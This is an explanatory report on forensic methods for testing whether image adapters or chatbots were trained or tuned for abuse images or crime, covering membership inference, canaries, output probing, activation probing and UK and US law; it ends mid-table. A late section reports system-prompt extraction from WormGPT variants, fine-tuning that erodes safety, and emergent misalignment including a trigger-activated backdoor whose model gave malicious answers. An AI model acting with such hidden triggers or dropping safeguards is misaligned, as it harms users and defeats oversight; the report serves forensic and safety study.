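An examiner may get the wrong false positive rate for x by running the test on other items that the model certainly never saw and counting how many it flags. Zhang and colleagues show why with a small invented example. Suppose that half of all models trained without x would give it a low error by chance, but would give every other unseen item a high error. An examiner who tries the test on 1,000 other unseen items gets no false positives, yet the true false positive rate for x is 50 percent. That rate is defined by keeping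 x fixed and varying the model, whereas the examiner tested many items on one model.

Unseen items may also differ from the disputed one for reasons unrelated to training. News articles published after a model's training ended mention later events, so the model may predict their text less well than that of an older article that was also absent from its training data. Even an author's unpublished drafts can be a misleading comparison for the published work, because publication changes what the model learns. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have written about "Leo Osborne". A model trained on the web with every passage from her books removed would still predict "Harry Potter" more readily, because of the reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the model had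 learned from the books.

### Canaries and extraction

The calculation becomes simple if the data's owner prepares for it before publishing. A canary is a meaningless item, such as a random number, that the owner adds to the data so that a later test can look for it. The owner draws the canary at random from a set of candidates, X, and publishes only that one. If a model later seems to have used the data, an examiner ranks all the candidates by how familiar the model finds them and reports a finding if the real canary is among the top k. Zhang and colleagues prove that

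FPR ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of candidates. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and the examiner accepts a place in the top 10. A model that never learned from the data will still rank the candidates in some order, and 10 of them will be at the top. The owner's draw was random and had no influence on the model, so the chance that it picked one of those 10 is 10/1,000, or 1 percent. With a random nine-digit number there are a billion candidates, and a place in the top 10 has a false positive rate of one in 100 million. Two canaries drawn independently from lists of 1,000, each in the top 10, would give one in 10,000.

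This doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model, so nobody has to train another model. But the canary must be drawn at random and must not influence the rest of the training data. A watermark spread through the published data works on a similar principle.

Canaries are of little use for abuse images, because pictures already in circulation contain none and the police could hardly add some and redistribute them. The formula doesn't apply to canary-like marks, such as a website's logo on every picture in a series, because nobody chose them at random from a list.

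Extraction avoids the problem in another way. If a model produces a long passage or a detailed picture that matches the disputed one, and a vast number of other outputs were equally plausible, a chance match is very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues put the false positive rate at roughly |P|/|U|, where |P| is the number of prompts the examiner tries and |U| is the number of outputs that would be about equally likely from a model that had never seen the item. A thousand prompts and a billion plausible outputs would give a rate of one in a million. Nobody can count the plausible outputs exactly, so the figure is only a guide to what makes an extraction convincing. The output should be long or detailed, and the prompt should be short and not contain the answer.

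An examiner who tried to extract an abuse image from a model would be trying to generate one, which is unlawful in the United States and elsewhere. However, a seized computer may already hold images the suspect generated. If one of them closely matches a known abuse image, an expert can compare the two without running the model. Before attributing the match to the training data, the expert would need to rule out that the user gave the software the original picture to alter, as many image programs allow, because the copied details would then have come from the input and not from the weights.

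### An experiment with a known answer

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had a nearly identical model trained without the disputed items, which is not available in a real dispute. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data, the order in which the data was used, and weights saved during training.

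The researchers prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The two documents in each pair came from the same source and were similar in length and in how predictable they were to the model. The researchers chose one document from each pair by coin flip. They then repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of the model's training, replacing 0.135 percent of the original text with the chosen documents. The institute's own version of the model, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replaced text, served as the comparison.

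The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the inserted document once and had never seen either document before. One exposure made each token of an inserted document about 2.2 percent more probable on average, relative to its partner. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85 percent of pairs, so training clearly left a trace.

The trace was still too faint to identify individual documents. Scoring each document by how much more probable it was under the new model than under the twin gave an AUROC of 0.767. With one threshold for all kinds of document, set to wrongly flag 1 percent of the held-out ones, the test caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily because the effect varied between documents by more than its average size. If 0.2 percent of the documents in a collection had been in the training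 data, more than 99 percent of those flagged would be false positives.

Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the share caught to 8.8 percent, and adding a separate threshold for each kind of document raised it to 31 percent. Short, formulaic Stack Exchange posts were the easiest to identify. These improvements require unseen documents of the same kind and a comparison model as close as the twin.

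Collections were much easier. A test on 13 matched pairs would detect real training 80 percent of the time (its power) with a 5 percent false positive rate. That rate is too high for a criminal accusation, but it falls quickly as the collection grows. By the same approximation, about 31 pairs would be enough for a false positive rate of one in 1,000. The number also depends on the comparison model:

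| Comparison model | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 | 13 |
| A model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The published weights from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |

Tests that used no comparison model did little better than guessing, with a best AUROC of 0.566. They mostly measured how predictable a document was, and the documents in each pair had been matched to be equally predictable.

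Individual documents were easier to detect if they were repeated in training. At the 1 percent false positive rate, the test caught 6 percent of arXiv papers that appeared once in training, 14 percent of those that appeared twice, 41 percent of those that appeared four times and 79 percent of those that appeared eight times. Each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs, so one or two held-out papers set the threshold and the exact percentages are uncertain. After the developer's full process of further training to turn the model into a chatbot, 89 percent of the average effect remained.

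These results all come from one fairly small language model. Banaei and colleagues added the collection-level tests after settling their original plan, so the figure of 13 pairs needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

### When lawful data looks like unlawful data

The same experiment showed how a careful examiner could reach a confident but false conclusion. Documents that neither model had seen also became more probable if they resembled the inserted ones. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv papers, and tokens in other, unseen arXiv papers became about 4.3 percent more probable. Being in the training data added only about 2.3 percent more, so the spillover from similar data was larger than the effect the test was meant to detect.

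Testing more documents doesn't remove the bias, because they all share it. When the researchers compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Comparing the papers with other unseen arXiv papers largely cancels the bias, so the experiment used matched pairs.

If image adapters behave the same way, a man who trained one on lawful adult pornography could be wrongly accused of using abuse images. His adapter might estimate the noise in known abuse images better than the base model does, because the two kinds of image share poses, lighting and camera angles. An examiner who compared the adapter's results on those images with its results on landscapes would see a large difference and might conclude that he had trained on the abuse images. A fair test would compare them with other abuse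 images that he could not have used. If the adapter improves on the base model equally for both sets, the test has detected similar content, not training on those particular images.

Lawful photographs of a victim could cause the same error. An adapter trained on a child's family photographs may respond more strongly to abuse images of that child, even if the maker never had them. To tell whether the adapter was trained on the abuse images or only on the family photographs, an examiner would need, for comparison, other abuse images of the same child that the maker certainly did not have. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in image adapters, so an expert who relies on a membership test should measure it for the kind of adapter in question.

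### Testing a collection of pictures

Dubiński and colleagues designed their method, CDI, to let a neutral arbitrator test whether a diffusion model learned from an owner's pictures. It needs two sets of pictures. Set P contains the published pictures that the developer may have used, and set U contains unpublished pictures that the developer could not have had. The method works as follows:

1. The arbitrator divides each set into a control part and a test part.
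2. The model processes every picture. Software records several measurements that tend to differ for training pictures, such as the error of the noise estimate. One of the new measurements replaces the most influential parts of the compressed picture with noise and checks how well the model copes.
3. A small scoring model learns from the control parts to combine these measurements into one score that separates P from U.
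4. The arbitrator scores the test parts and uses a t-test to check whether the average for P is significantly higher. If it isn't, the result is inconclusive.

Weak evidence from single pictures can add up. Suppose that 70 published heron photographs have an average score of 0.58 and 70 unpublished ones average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The scores overlap so much that a random published picture scores higher than a random unpublished one only about 61 percent of the time. But averages of 70 pictures vary much less than single scores, and the p-value for the difference is about 0.01. Dubiński and colleagues report that CDI can identify training data with more than 99 percent confidence from as few as 70 pictures, and can still work when the developer used only part of the collection.

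That 99 percent confidence means that a difference this large would be rare if the model had not learned from P and the two sets were otherwise alike. It is not the probability that the accusation is true. If the photographer published her sharpest pictures and kept the blurred ones, the scoring model could learn to separate sharp from blurred, and the t-test would confirm a real difference that had nothing to do with training. CDI produced no false positives in the paper's experiments, but these used models trained on public datasets that already had a separate set of comparable test pictures. A photographer's archive or a collection of abuse images may not have one.

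Police might have comparable pictures if they had seized an abuser's camera and found that he had shared only some of its photographs. They would still need to show that the rest had never circulated and that his choice of which to share had not affected the scores.

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that an older version of dataset inference, meant to detect stolen classifiers, could wrongly identify a model as stolen when it had been trained independently on different data of the same kind. They confirmed this in experiments where the tester could only query the suspect model. In a simplified mathematical case, the false positive rate was still 31 percent after the accuser had revealed 10,000 private items. CDI uses different measurements and fits its scoring model to the suspect model itself, so these rates do not apply to it. But an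 expert who uses any form of dataset inference should test it on models trained independently on similar pictures.

*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid the need for unpublished pictures. It uses a different kind of image generator to make an altered version of each disputed picture, and treats these versions as pictures the suspect model was not trained on. It also passes the disputed pictures through the same generator's autoencoder, so that both sets carry similar digital traces. A statistical method then estimates what share of the disputed collection was in the training data.

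On four models that build images piece by piece, the estimates were wrong by 6 to 13 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the statistical method. On the one diffusion model tested, the average error was 22 to 28 points, compared with 6.5 to 9.5 points with genuine unseen pictures. Processing the disputed pictures with the autoencoder, a step meant to make the comparison fairer, made the diffusion results worse with all four statistical methods.

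The experiments also didn't test the case that matters most to an innocent defendant, in which the maker used none of the disputed pictures, so they give no false positive rate. Łapacz and colleagues estimate what share of a collection went into the model, not what share of the model's training data came from that collection. The second share would matter under a law that applies to systems made "primarily" for abuse images. Another practical obstacle is that using a generator to make altered versions of abuse images would create new abuse images.

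### Whether small fine-tunes are easier to test

Most of this research concerns models trained on huge datasets. A hobbyist's adapter may have been trained on only a few dozen pictures, each used many times, and the OLMo 2 results suggest that such repetition should leave a much stronger trace. If the examiner knows the exact base model, they can also measure how much the later training changed the response to each disputed picture. This removes one source of confusion, since a base model trained on pictures from the web may already have been trained on some abuse images.

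Zhang and colleagues' argument is also weaker here, because training an adapter takes little compute. An examiner could train 99 adapters from the same base model, with the same settings, on plausible lawful pictures. If the seized adapter responded more strongly to the disputed pictures than all 99 did, the p-value would be 1/100. But this is valid only if the 99 adapters fairly represent what the accused would have made without those pictures. Removing one picture from a billion leaves a clear alternative training set, but if the disputed pictures would have been the whole set, the examiner has to guess what an innocent maker would have used instead. If the defendant says what he trained on, the comparison is more definite, because the examiner can retrain the adapter with and without the disputed pictures.

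Several studies have found traces of training data in fine-tuned models. In *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation Against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues report that diffusion models with LoRA adapters are vulnerable to membership inference, which tests whether a given picture was in the training data. They also propose a training method that protects against it, so a negative test does not prove that the picture was absent. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, Pang and Wang (2025) developed a test for fine-tuned models that does not need the weights. In this field, "vulnerable" usually means that a test does clearly better than chance, a much lower standard than a court would require.

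A test on photographs of faces shows how much claims about a collection can differ from claims about a single picture. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Face Images Against Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion Models*, Holme, Storgaard and Bigdeli (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,120 staff photographs from the Technical University of Denmark. They generated 2,500 pictures with this model and another 2,500 with a model fine-tuned on staff photographs from Aalborg University, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. They then gave the classifier real photographs.

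The classifier separated the photographs used in training from those of Aalborg staff with an AUROC of 0.86. When the comparison photographs also came from the Technical University but had not been used in training, the AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing, although the fine-tuned model had gone through its training photographs hundreds of times. The classifier had probably learned what the university's photographs had in common, such as the background or lighting. The 0.86 was also partly an artefact. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's pictures with ones from the unmodified base model, the AUROC was still 0.66, because the classifier could recognise Aalborg's style and treat everything else as a match.

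Holme and colleagues conclude that their method works for datasets but not for individual pictures. Similar evidence might suggest that an adapter was trained on one photographer's series, but it could not show whether the maker used a particular picture. The method relies on generated images, so examiners often cannot use it on a suspected CSAM adapter. An examiner who has the weights might get better results by measuring noise-estimation errors, which this method does not do.

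Small training sets also limit the examiner's evidence. An adapter trained on 20 pictures gives the examiner only 20 items to combine, well short of the 70 that CDI needed. The examiner's copy of a picture may also differ from the one the maker used, perhaps because a website cropped or compressed it. Banaei and colleagues found a comparable problem with text. When they tested papers using text from the PDF instead of the source file the model had learned from, only about a third of the effect remained.

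Other research tries to produce more than a yes-or-no answer. *CGI-DM* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for testing whether someone fine-tuned a diffusion model on particular copyrighted images. The method removes part of the information in a picture, then uses the differences between the base model and the fine-tuned model to restore it. If the restored picture closely matches the original, this suggests that the original was in the training set. A jury would find this easier to understand than a p-value. With abuse images, however, the examiner would need a copy of the picture being tested and would be reconstructing an abuse image from it.

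Researchers have also used the size and pattern of an adapter's weight changes to estimate how many pictures it was trained on. This could help check a developer's account. If she produces a folder of 20 costume photographs and the estimate is several times higher, she may have left some out, though the estimate would not reveal what they showed. The learning rate and the length of training also affect the weights, so the expert would need to calibrate the estimate on adapters made with the same settings.

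### Who may hold the comparison pictures

A membership test needs the disputed pictures themselves. The hash lists that charities share with technology companies won't work, because a model can't process a hash as a picture. A fair test also needs comparable abuse images that the maker did not use, so whoever runs it must be allowed to hold both sets.

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 provides a defence for people who need to make copies of indecent photographs to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. A "legitimate reason" is a defence to possession. Police forces share a national database of such images, and the Internet Watch Foundation handles them under an arrangement with police and prosecutors. University researchers have no general permission to build a collection, and a good scientific purpose may not be a sufficient defence.

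NCMEC receives and reviews abuse images under US federal law, but the law is stricter about material in a criminal case, which must stay in the custody of the government or the court. A court must refuse a defence request for a copy as long as the government gives the defence a reasonable opportunity to examine the material at a government facility. A defence expert would therefore probably have to run a membership test on government premises, and would need access to both the disputed pictures and the comparison set. Without the comparison set, the expert could check the arithmetic but not whether the two sets were alike, and a mismatch between them is the most likely reason for dataset inference to go wrong.

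An examiner may not need to match particular pictures to show that an adapter learned from some kind of abuse images. A classifier like the one Africa and colleagues built tests the weights for that category of training content.

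## Testing what the model produces

The simplest way to find out what an adapter does is to load it, enter some prompts and examine the pictures it produces, a method called behavioural probing. It requires no training records or copies of the training pictures, and a jury can see the results for itself, but the law often prohibits it for a suspected CSAM adapter.

Testing a model's output can support three different findings, and an expert should state in the report which one is meant. Suppose an examiner suspects that somebody made an adapter for drawing herons. One picture of a heron, under any prompt, shows that the model can draw herons. If herons often appear when the prompt asks only for "a bird beside a lake", the model draws them readily. Neither result shows that the adapter is responsible, because the base model may draw herons just as readily without it. To show specialisation,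 the examiner has to compare the two and find that the model draws herons far more often with the adapter.

### A controlled comparison

A fair test of the heron adapter could work as follows:

1. Before making any pictures, the examiner writes down the prompts, the number of pictures and what will count as a heron. The prompts mention birds or lakes but never herons.
2. The examiner makes 200 pictures with the exact base model found alongside the adapter, and records the random seed for each.
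3. The examiner makes 200 more with the adapter loaded at the strength its user had set, using the same prompts and seeds. Each pair of pictures starts from the same noise, so any difference within a pair comes from the adapter.
4. The examiner repeats this with several lawful adapters for the same base model, chosen because their subjects are close to herons.
5. A colleague shuffles all the pictures, and people who don't know which model made which picture mark the herons.

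The results might look like this:

| Model | Pictures showing a heron, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 12 |
| With the suspect adapter | 130 |
| With an adapter for ducks | 8 |
| With an adapter for wetland landscapes | 31 |
| With an adapter for Japanese prints | 44 |

In 120 of the 200 pairs, a heron appears only in the picture made with the suspect adapter, and in two pairs only in the base model's picture. If the adapter made no difference, those 122 pairs should split about evenly, so chance can't explain the result. But the adapter for Japanese prints passes the same test. If 35 pairs had a heron only in that adapter's picture and 3 pairs had one only in the base model's picture, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Nobody trained that adapter to draw herons, but wading birds are common in Japanese prints, and it learned to draw them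 along with the style.

Almost every fine-tune changes what a model draws, so a difference from the base model is weak evidence of a prohibited purpose. The lawful adapters show how much tuning can change a model's pictures without such a purpose. As with the lineage scores, the number of comparison models limits what an expert can claim. With only three lawful adapters, the p-value can't be lower than 1/4, however many pictures the examiner generates.

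With a full fine-tune or a merged checkpoint, the model's immediate parent takes the place of the base model in this comparison.

### Why finding nothing proves little

If none of 1,000 pictures shows a heron, the true rate under the prompts used is probably below 0.3 percent. Other prompts may give a different rate, because an adapter may respond mainly to a trigger word that the examiner never typed. Guessing that word is impractical. Stable Diffusion 1.5 splits prompts into tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000, which allows more than two billion two-token triggers. Most of the 100,200 CivitAI adapter descriptions that Yuan and colleagues collected listed no trigger words.

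They also measured how often ordinary prompts miss what an adapter has learned. They trained 50 adapters, each on pictures of one celebrity, and had captioning software write prompts from other pictures of that person. A classifier then checked whether the resulting images showed the celebrity's face. The test identified the celebrity for only 6 percent of the adapters, though it made no false identifications. For adapters trained on cartoon characters, it identified the character in 66 percent of cases.

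However, an unknown trigger does not always hide the subject. In another experiment, the researchers trained celebrity adapters with trigger words unrelated to the person. The same ordinary prompts, without the triggers, now revealed 60 percent of the subjects. Yuan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning causes stronger memorisation when the trigger is odd. The triggers were simple, and nobody had designed the adapters to evade a test.

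The laboratory's own setup can also cause a negative result. The examiner may have loaded the adapter on the wrong base model or at too low a strength, or left on a safety filter that blanks out certain pictures. Prompts recovered from the suspect's computer make the test much stronger, because they may contain the trigger. The examiner should also run these prompts on the base model and the lawful adapters. If a meaningless word produces herons only when the suspect adapter is loaded, that is good evidence of specialisation.

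### Why a positive result can mislead

An examiner who types "a grey heron standing in reeds" and gets one has learned very little about whether the model was specialised. The prompt described the picture, and many general-purpose models would have produced the same one. Software that searches for effective prompts makes this problem worse. It tries thousands of small changes to the wording and keeps those that bring the output closer to the target, so it may get the target from a model that nobody specialised.

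Yuan and colleagues tried one such search tool on the celebrity adapters. It found the right person for 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on which of two image-recognition programs checked the pictures. But the published accuracy figures imply that it also wrongly flagged 76 to 96 percent of the cases where the adapter had not learned the celebrity in question. A second search tool, with the better of the two programs, found the right person for 76 percent and wrongly flagged about 26 percent.

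The recognisers are partly responsible. One was 89 percent accurate on real photographs of the celebrities, but Yuan and colleagues found that such software is much less reliable on generated images. The first search tool also used the recogniser's output to determine when a prompt had succeeded, so a search could end on a picture that the software matched to the person but that didn't look like them. An examiner who uses automatic scoring therefore needs to measure its errors on pictures from models known not to have been built or tuned for the prohibited purpose.

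In abuse cases, human scorers can judge only how old a generated figure looks, because it has no real age, and they may disagree about borderline pictures. The expert's report should include how often they disagreed.

The same cautions apply to pictures the suspect has already made. A folder of saved abuse images shows what he could produce with his software, but he may have deleted hundreds of failures and refined his prompts for weeks. Examiners can't tell from the folder how much the adapter contributed unless they also have the base model's results for the same prompts and seeds.

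### Making test images in the UK

In England and Wales, generating a realistic abuse image means making an indecent pseudo-photograph, which is an offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978. The crime-investigation defence in section 46B, introduced by the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers an examiner's possession of the generator but not the images it produces. Those come under section 1B of the 1978 Act, which the *Online Safety Act 2023* amended to add a defence for Ofcom.

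The defence in section 46B requires only that the person acted for a purpose such as investigating crime, while section 1B requires that making the image was *necessary* for that purpose. An examiner who could have answered the question from the training folder, or with a method that avoids output, may find it hard to prove necessity. The case for generating anything weakens as those other methods improve.

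A company checking its own model before release is in a worse position, since it usually isn't investigating a particular crime. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, companies either cannot legally test whether a model can produce CSAM or face significant legal risk if they do. Parliament responded with a "technology testing defence" in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including making indecent pseudo-photographs and possessing a CSA image-generator.

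Section 111 covers testing whether somebody may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether people could use it for that. A tester's report should keep the same distinction between purpose and capability.

Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking them an offence punishable by a fine, and charge fees. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely testers. The government also promises an expert group to design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

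Ministers have had the power to make these regulations since 29 June 2026, but the defence will not exist until they use it. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and none appear to have been made by early December 2026. Until they are made, a tester has to rely on the older defences. An expert instructed by an accused person should in any case prefer the defence for criminal proceedings, because it doesn't depend on a minister's permission.

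### The position in the United States

US federal law has no exemption for people who test whether a model can produce CSAM, as Mithani (2025) explains in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Arkansas's possession law has one, but it does not protect testers from federal charges.

A tester also cannot be sure in advance that a particular picture will be lawful. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material of this kind but not, for example, fake pornographic images of real teenage girls. A federal statute, section 1466A, covers obscene computer-generated images of children (Traverse Legal, *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal*). Obscenity depends partly on community standards, which a jury applies after the tester has made the picture.

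Mithani describes several ways to protect testers. Congress could pass a narrow safe harbour, a rule that shields people from liability if they meet set conditions. The Justice Department could instead promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith computer security research in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either one. Critics fear that offenders would pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the protection to a company's employees and contractors.

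Pfefferkorn repeated the call early in 2026, after a scandal over images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Newser quotes her as asking Congress for immediate hearings and a safe harbour for responsible testing. No bill to create one appears to have been introduced since. The proposed PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025 would offer limited liability protection, but it focuses on finding and removing CSAM in training data. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ENFORCE Act, which according to Senator Cornyn's announcement would make the penalties for creating or distributing AI-generated CSAM as severe as those for other CSAM.

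### Testing with lawful substitutes

Testers who can't request the prohibited output sometimes test for its lawful components. Thorn, a US charity that builds child-protection software, reasons that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can combine the two. A tester can check each ability separately without creating an abuse image.

The inference is reasonable as a warning to a developer, but a model that lacks one concept is not necessarily safe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model whose developers had filtered out about 94 percent of the training pictures for one concept, such as children. The model could still produce a combination that included the concept, in this case a child wearing glasses. Measuring how often the substitute test is wrong about CSAM requires someone with legal authority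 to run the prohibited test as well.

The substitute test has a worse defect in a criminal case because it measures capability. Ordinary models can depict both ingredients, so a positive result does not distinguish a specialised adapter from a general-purpose model.

An adapter that specialises in abuse images may produce one even when the prompt is harmless, such as a request for a family on a beach. The examiner would then have obtained evidence of the specialisation by creating the material that the harmless prompt was meant to avoid.

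### Chatbots and hidden instructions

Language models are easier to test, because an examiner can usually ask one for a fraudulent email without breaking the law. But it is harder to tell from the answers whether anyone fine-tuned the model. An operator can put a general-purpose model behind a website and add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software sends to the model before each user's message. Users see a chatbot that has a new name and helps with crime, but they can't tell whether this comes from the weights or the system prompt.

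Criminals have sold chatbots advertised for writing malicious software and scam emails. One of them, WormGPT, appeared in 2023, and other sellers later reused its name. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (2025), by the security company Cato Networks, examines two of these later versions. The company's researchers persuaded the chatbots to reveal their system prompts and concluded that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. The sellers had adapted existing models instead of building new ones, but Cato Networks left open whether they had also fine-tuned them.

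A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, since models sometimes invent a system prompt or misidentify their developer. An examiner can check the account by giving the recovered instructions to the ordinary model, then asking it and the product the same questions. If both behave the same way, the instructions alone could explain the product's behavior, but the comparison can't rule out fine-tuning. Output-based lineage tests, such as the one that compares the first token of each answer, may identify the base model, but they can't rule out fine-tuning either.

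Seized files can settle whether a model's criminal specialisation depends on the operator's instructions. An examiner with the weights can run the model without those instructions, and any specialisation that remains must come from the weights or from whatever the base model already did. The system prompt can be better evidence of purpose than a fine-tune because it is a readable statement of what the operator wanted. Under section 46A, a "thing" includes a service, so someone who built an image service for CSAM with a system prompt could be guilty without having changed any weights.

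### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to help with crime even when its maker did not intend that. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that the model fully carried out rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. An examiner who compared the fine-tuned model only with its base model might mistake this increase for evidence of a criminal purpose. Comparing it with other models fine-tuned on harmless data would reveal the mistake, for the same reason that the Japanese prints were useful in the heron test.

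Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also change its answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the tuned model gave malicious or extreme answers about 20 percent of the time, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. The training data contained no such opinions or advice, so an examiner who inferred the data from these answers would have got it wrong.

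The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but changed the examples so that the user said the code was for a computer security class. This model did not show the broad misbehaviour. The effect depended on the context of the examples as well as the code, so there is reason to look for the training files before drawing conclusions about their author from a chatbot's answers.

In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when the user's message included a trigger. The resulting model gave malicious answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present and behaved almost normally without it. An examiner who didn't know the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong.

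## Reading specialisation from weights and internal activity

Testing an adapter's output can fail because the examiner doesn't know the right trigger word, and with a suspected CSAM adapter the test itself may be a crime. Non-generative assessment avoids both problems because the examiner studies the adapter's weights, or the internal activity of the model it changes, without generating any images.

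Adapters trained on the same subject, such as herons, tend to change a base model in similar ways. Nobody can identify the subject by looking at a weight matrix, but software can learn to recognise the similarity from adapters of known origin. Most of these methods therefore depend on a reference collection, and the quality of the adapters in it limits the quality of the results.

### Gaussian probing

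A diffusion model starts every new image from random noise. Suriyakumar and colleagues use the same kind of noise, called Gaussian because its values follow a bell curve, to find out how an adapter has changed a model. Their method, Gaussian probing, works as follows:

1. The examiner loads the suspect adapter on its base model.
2. The model receives a sample of random noise, with no written prompt, and runs 30 denoising steps. Nobody decodes the result into a picture.
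3. At each step, software records the activations of a chosen layer, which are the numbers that the layer passes on to the next one.
4. The software averages these numbers over all the steps, repeats the process with fresh noise, and averages again.
5. A classifier that has learned from adapters of known origin assigns the final average to a category.

With m samples of noise and T steps, the final average is

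Φ = (1/mT) · Σ H(j, t)

where H(j, t) is the list of activations for noise sample j at step t, and the sum covers every sample and step. Suppose the layer has only two activations and the examiner uses two samples and two steps. If the four recordings are (1, 4), (3, 2), (2, 5) and (2, 1), the average is (2, 3). A landscape adapter might give averages near (2, 3) and a portrait adapter averages near (5, 1), in which case a straight line could separate the two kinds. The real lists are much longer, but the classifier is about as simple.

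Measuring activations is useful because some weight changes affect a model's behaviour much more than others. For a small change in the weights, Δ, the activations shift by approximately J·Δ, where J describes how sensitive each activation is to each weight. If the network is insensitive to a change, the average activations barely shift, but a classifier that works directly on the weights gives that change as much importance as any other.

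Random noise also has a legal advantage. Other researchers improve methods of this type by searching for the inputs that best separate the categories. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided against this because the search could find inputs that would generate CSAM, and a court might see the search as evidence of intent to generate CSAM.

Even so, the method comes close to making an image, because the last denoising step leaves a compressed result in the computer's memory that a decoder could turn into a picture. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, point out that official guidance in Britain and the United States treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. A laboratory that saved the compressed result could therefore have a legal problem, depending on what the image would show. The examiner needs only the activations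 and can discard the compressed result, but should get legal advice before running the test.

### Content or quirks of the data

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tried the method on adapters they had trained themselves, 1,000 on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography. The base models were Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. They chose each adapter's rank, learning rate, length of training and number of pictures at random, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising one person's training habits. Some adapters were trained on a single picture or for a single step, so the classifier had to identify what an adapter had been trained on whether or not it had learned to draw it.

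For comparison, the researchers trained a second classifier on the raw weights, compressed to 256 numbers per layer. Both classifiers were almost perfect when the test adapters came from the same picture collections as the reference adapters. Both still did well in a harder test that held out one whole collection of ordinary pictures and one of pornography. Raw weights did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, and probing did better on SDXL.

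Classification from raw weights succeeded partly because of quirks in the picture collections. The researchers showed this by training classifiers to tell which of two collections an adapter had learned from. A method that responds only to pornographic content should separate a pornographic collection from an ordinary one, but not two collections of the same kind. Probing behaved this way on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, where its AUROC for two collections of the same kind was close to 0.5. Classifiers using raw weights could distinguish the collections even when they were of the same kind. On SDXL, probing also relied partly on such quirks.

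A classifier could wrongly implicate a defendant if it learns to detect an incidental feature of the training images instead of their content. For example, if the pornographic reference adapters were all trained on pictures from one website that compresses its images in an unusual way, the classifier might learn to recognise the compression and then flag an adapter trained on lawful landscapes from the same site.

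The size of the weight changes can also mislead a classifier. Suriyakumar and colleagues collected more than 1,000 SDXL adapters from CivitAI and used their descriptions, user reports and sample images to sort them into ordinary and pornographic. The pornographic adapters tended to have a higher rank (a median of 64 against 32) and a higher learning rate. A classifier given only the size of the changes in each layer did about as well as the one that used the compressed weights.

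They then rescaled the test adapters so that the changes in every layer had the same overall size, and ran the trained classifiers again:

| Method | AUROC before rescaling | AUROC after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

The false positive rate of the raw-weight classifier also rose by 20 percent. The classifier had evidently relied on size. That is a poor basis for an accusation, because a hobbyist can train a landscape adapter at a high rank for ordinary reasons. Probing did not depend on size in this test.

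### The test on CSAM adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues are the only researchers here who tested their method on adapters specialised for CSAM. They never possessed these adapters, which stayed with organisations legally authorised to hold them. The classifier had to label each adapter as ordinary, adult pornography or CSAM. The lawful adapters, about 1,000 ordinary and pornographic ones, came from CivitAI.

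| Base model | CSAM adapters | Detected | Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged as CSAM | Adult pornography adapters flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
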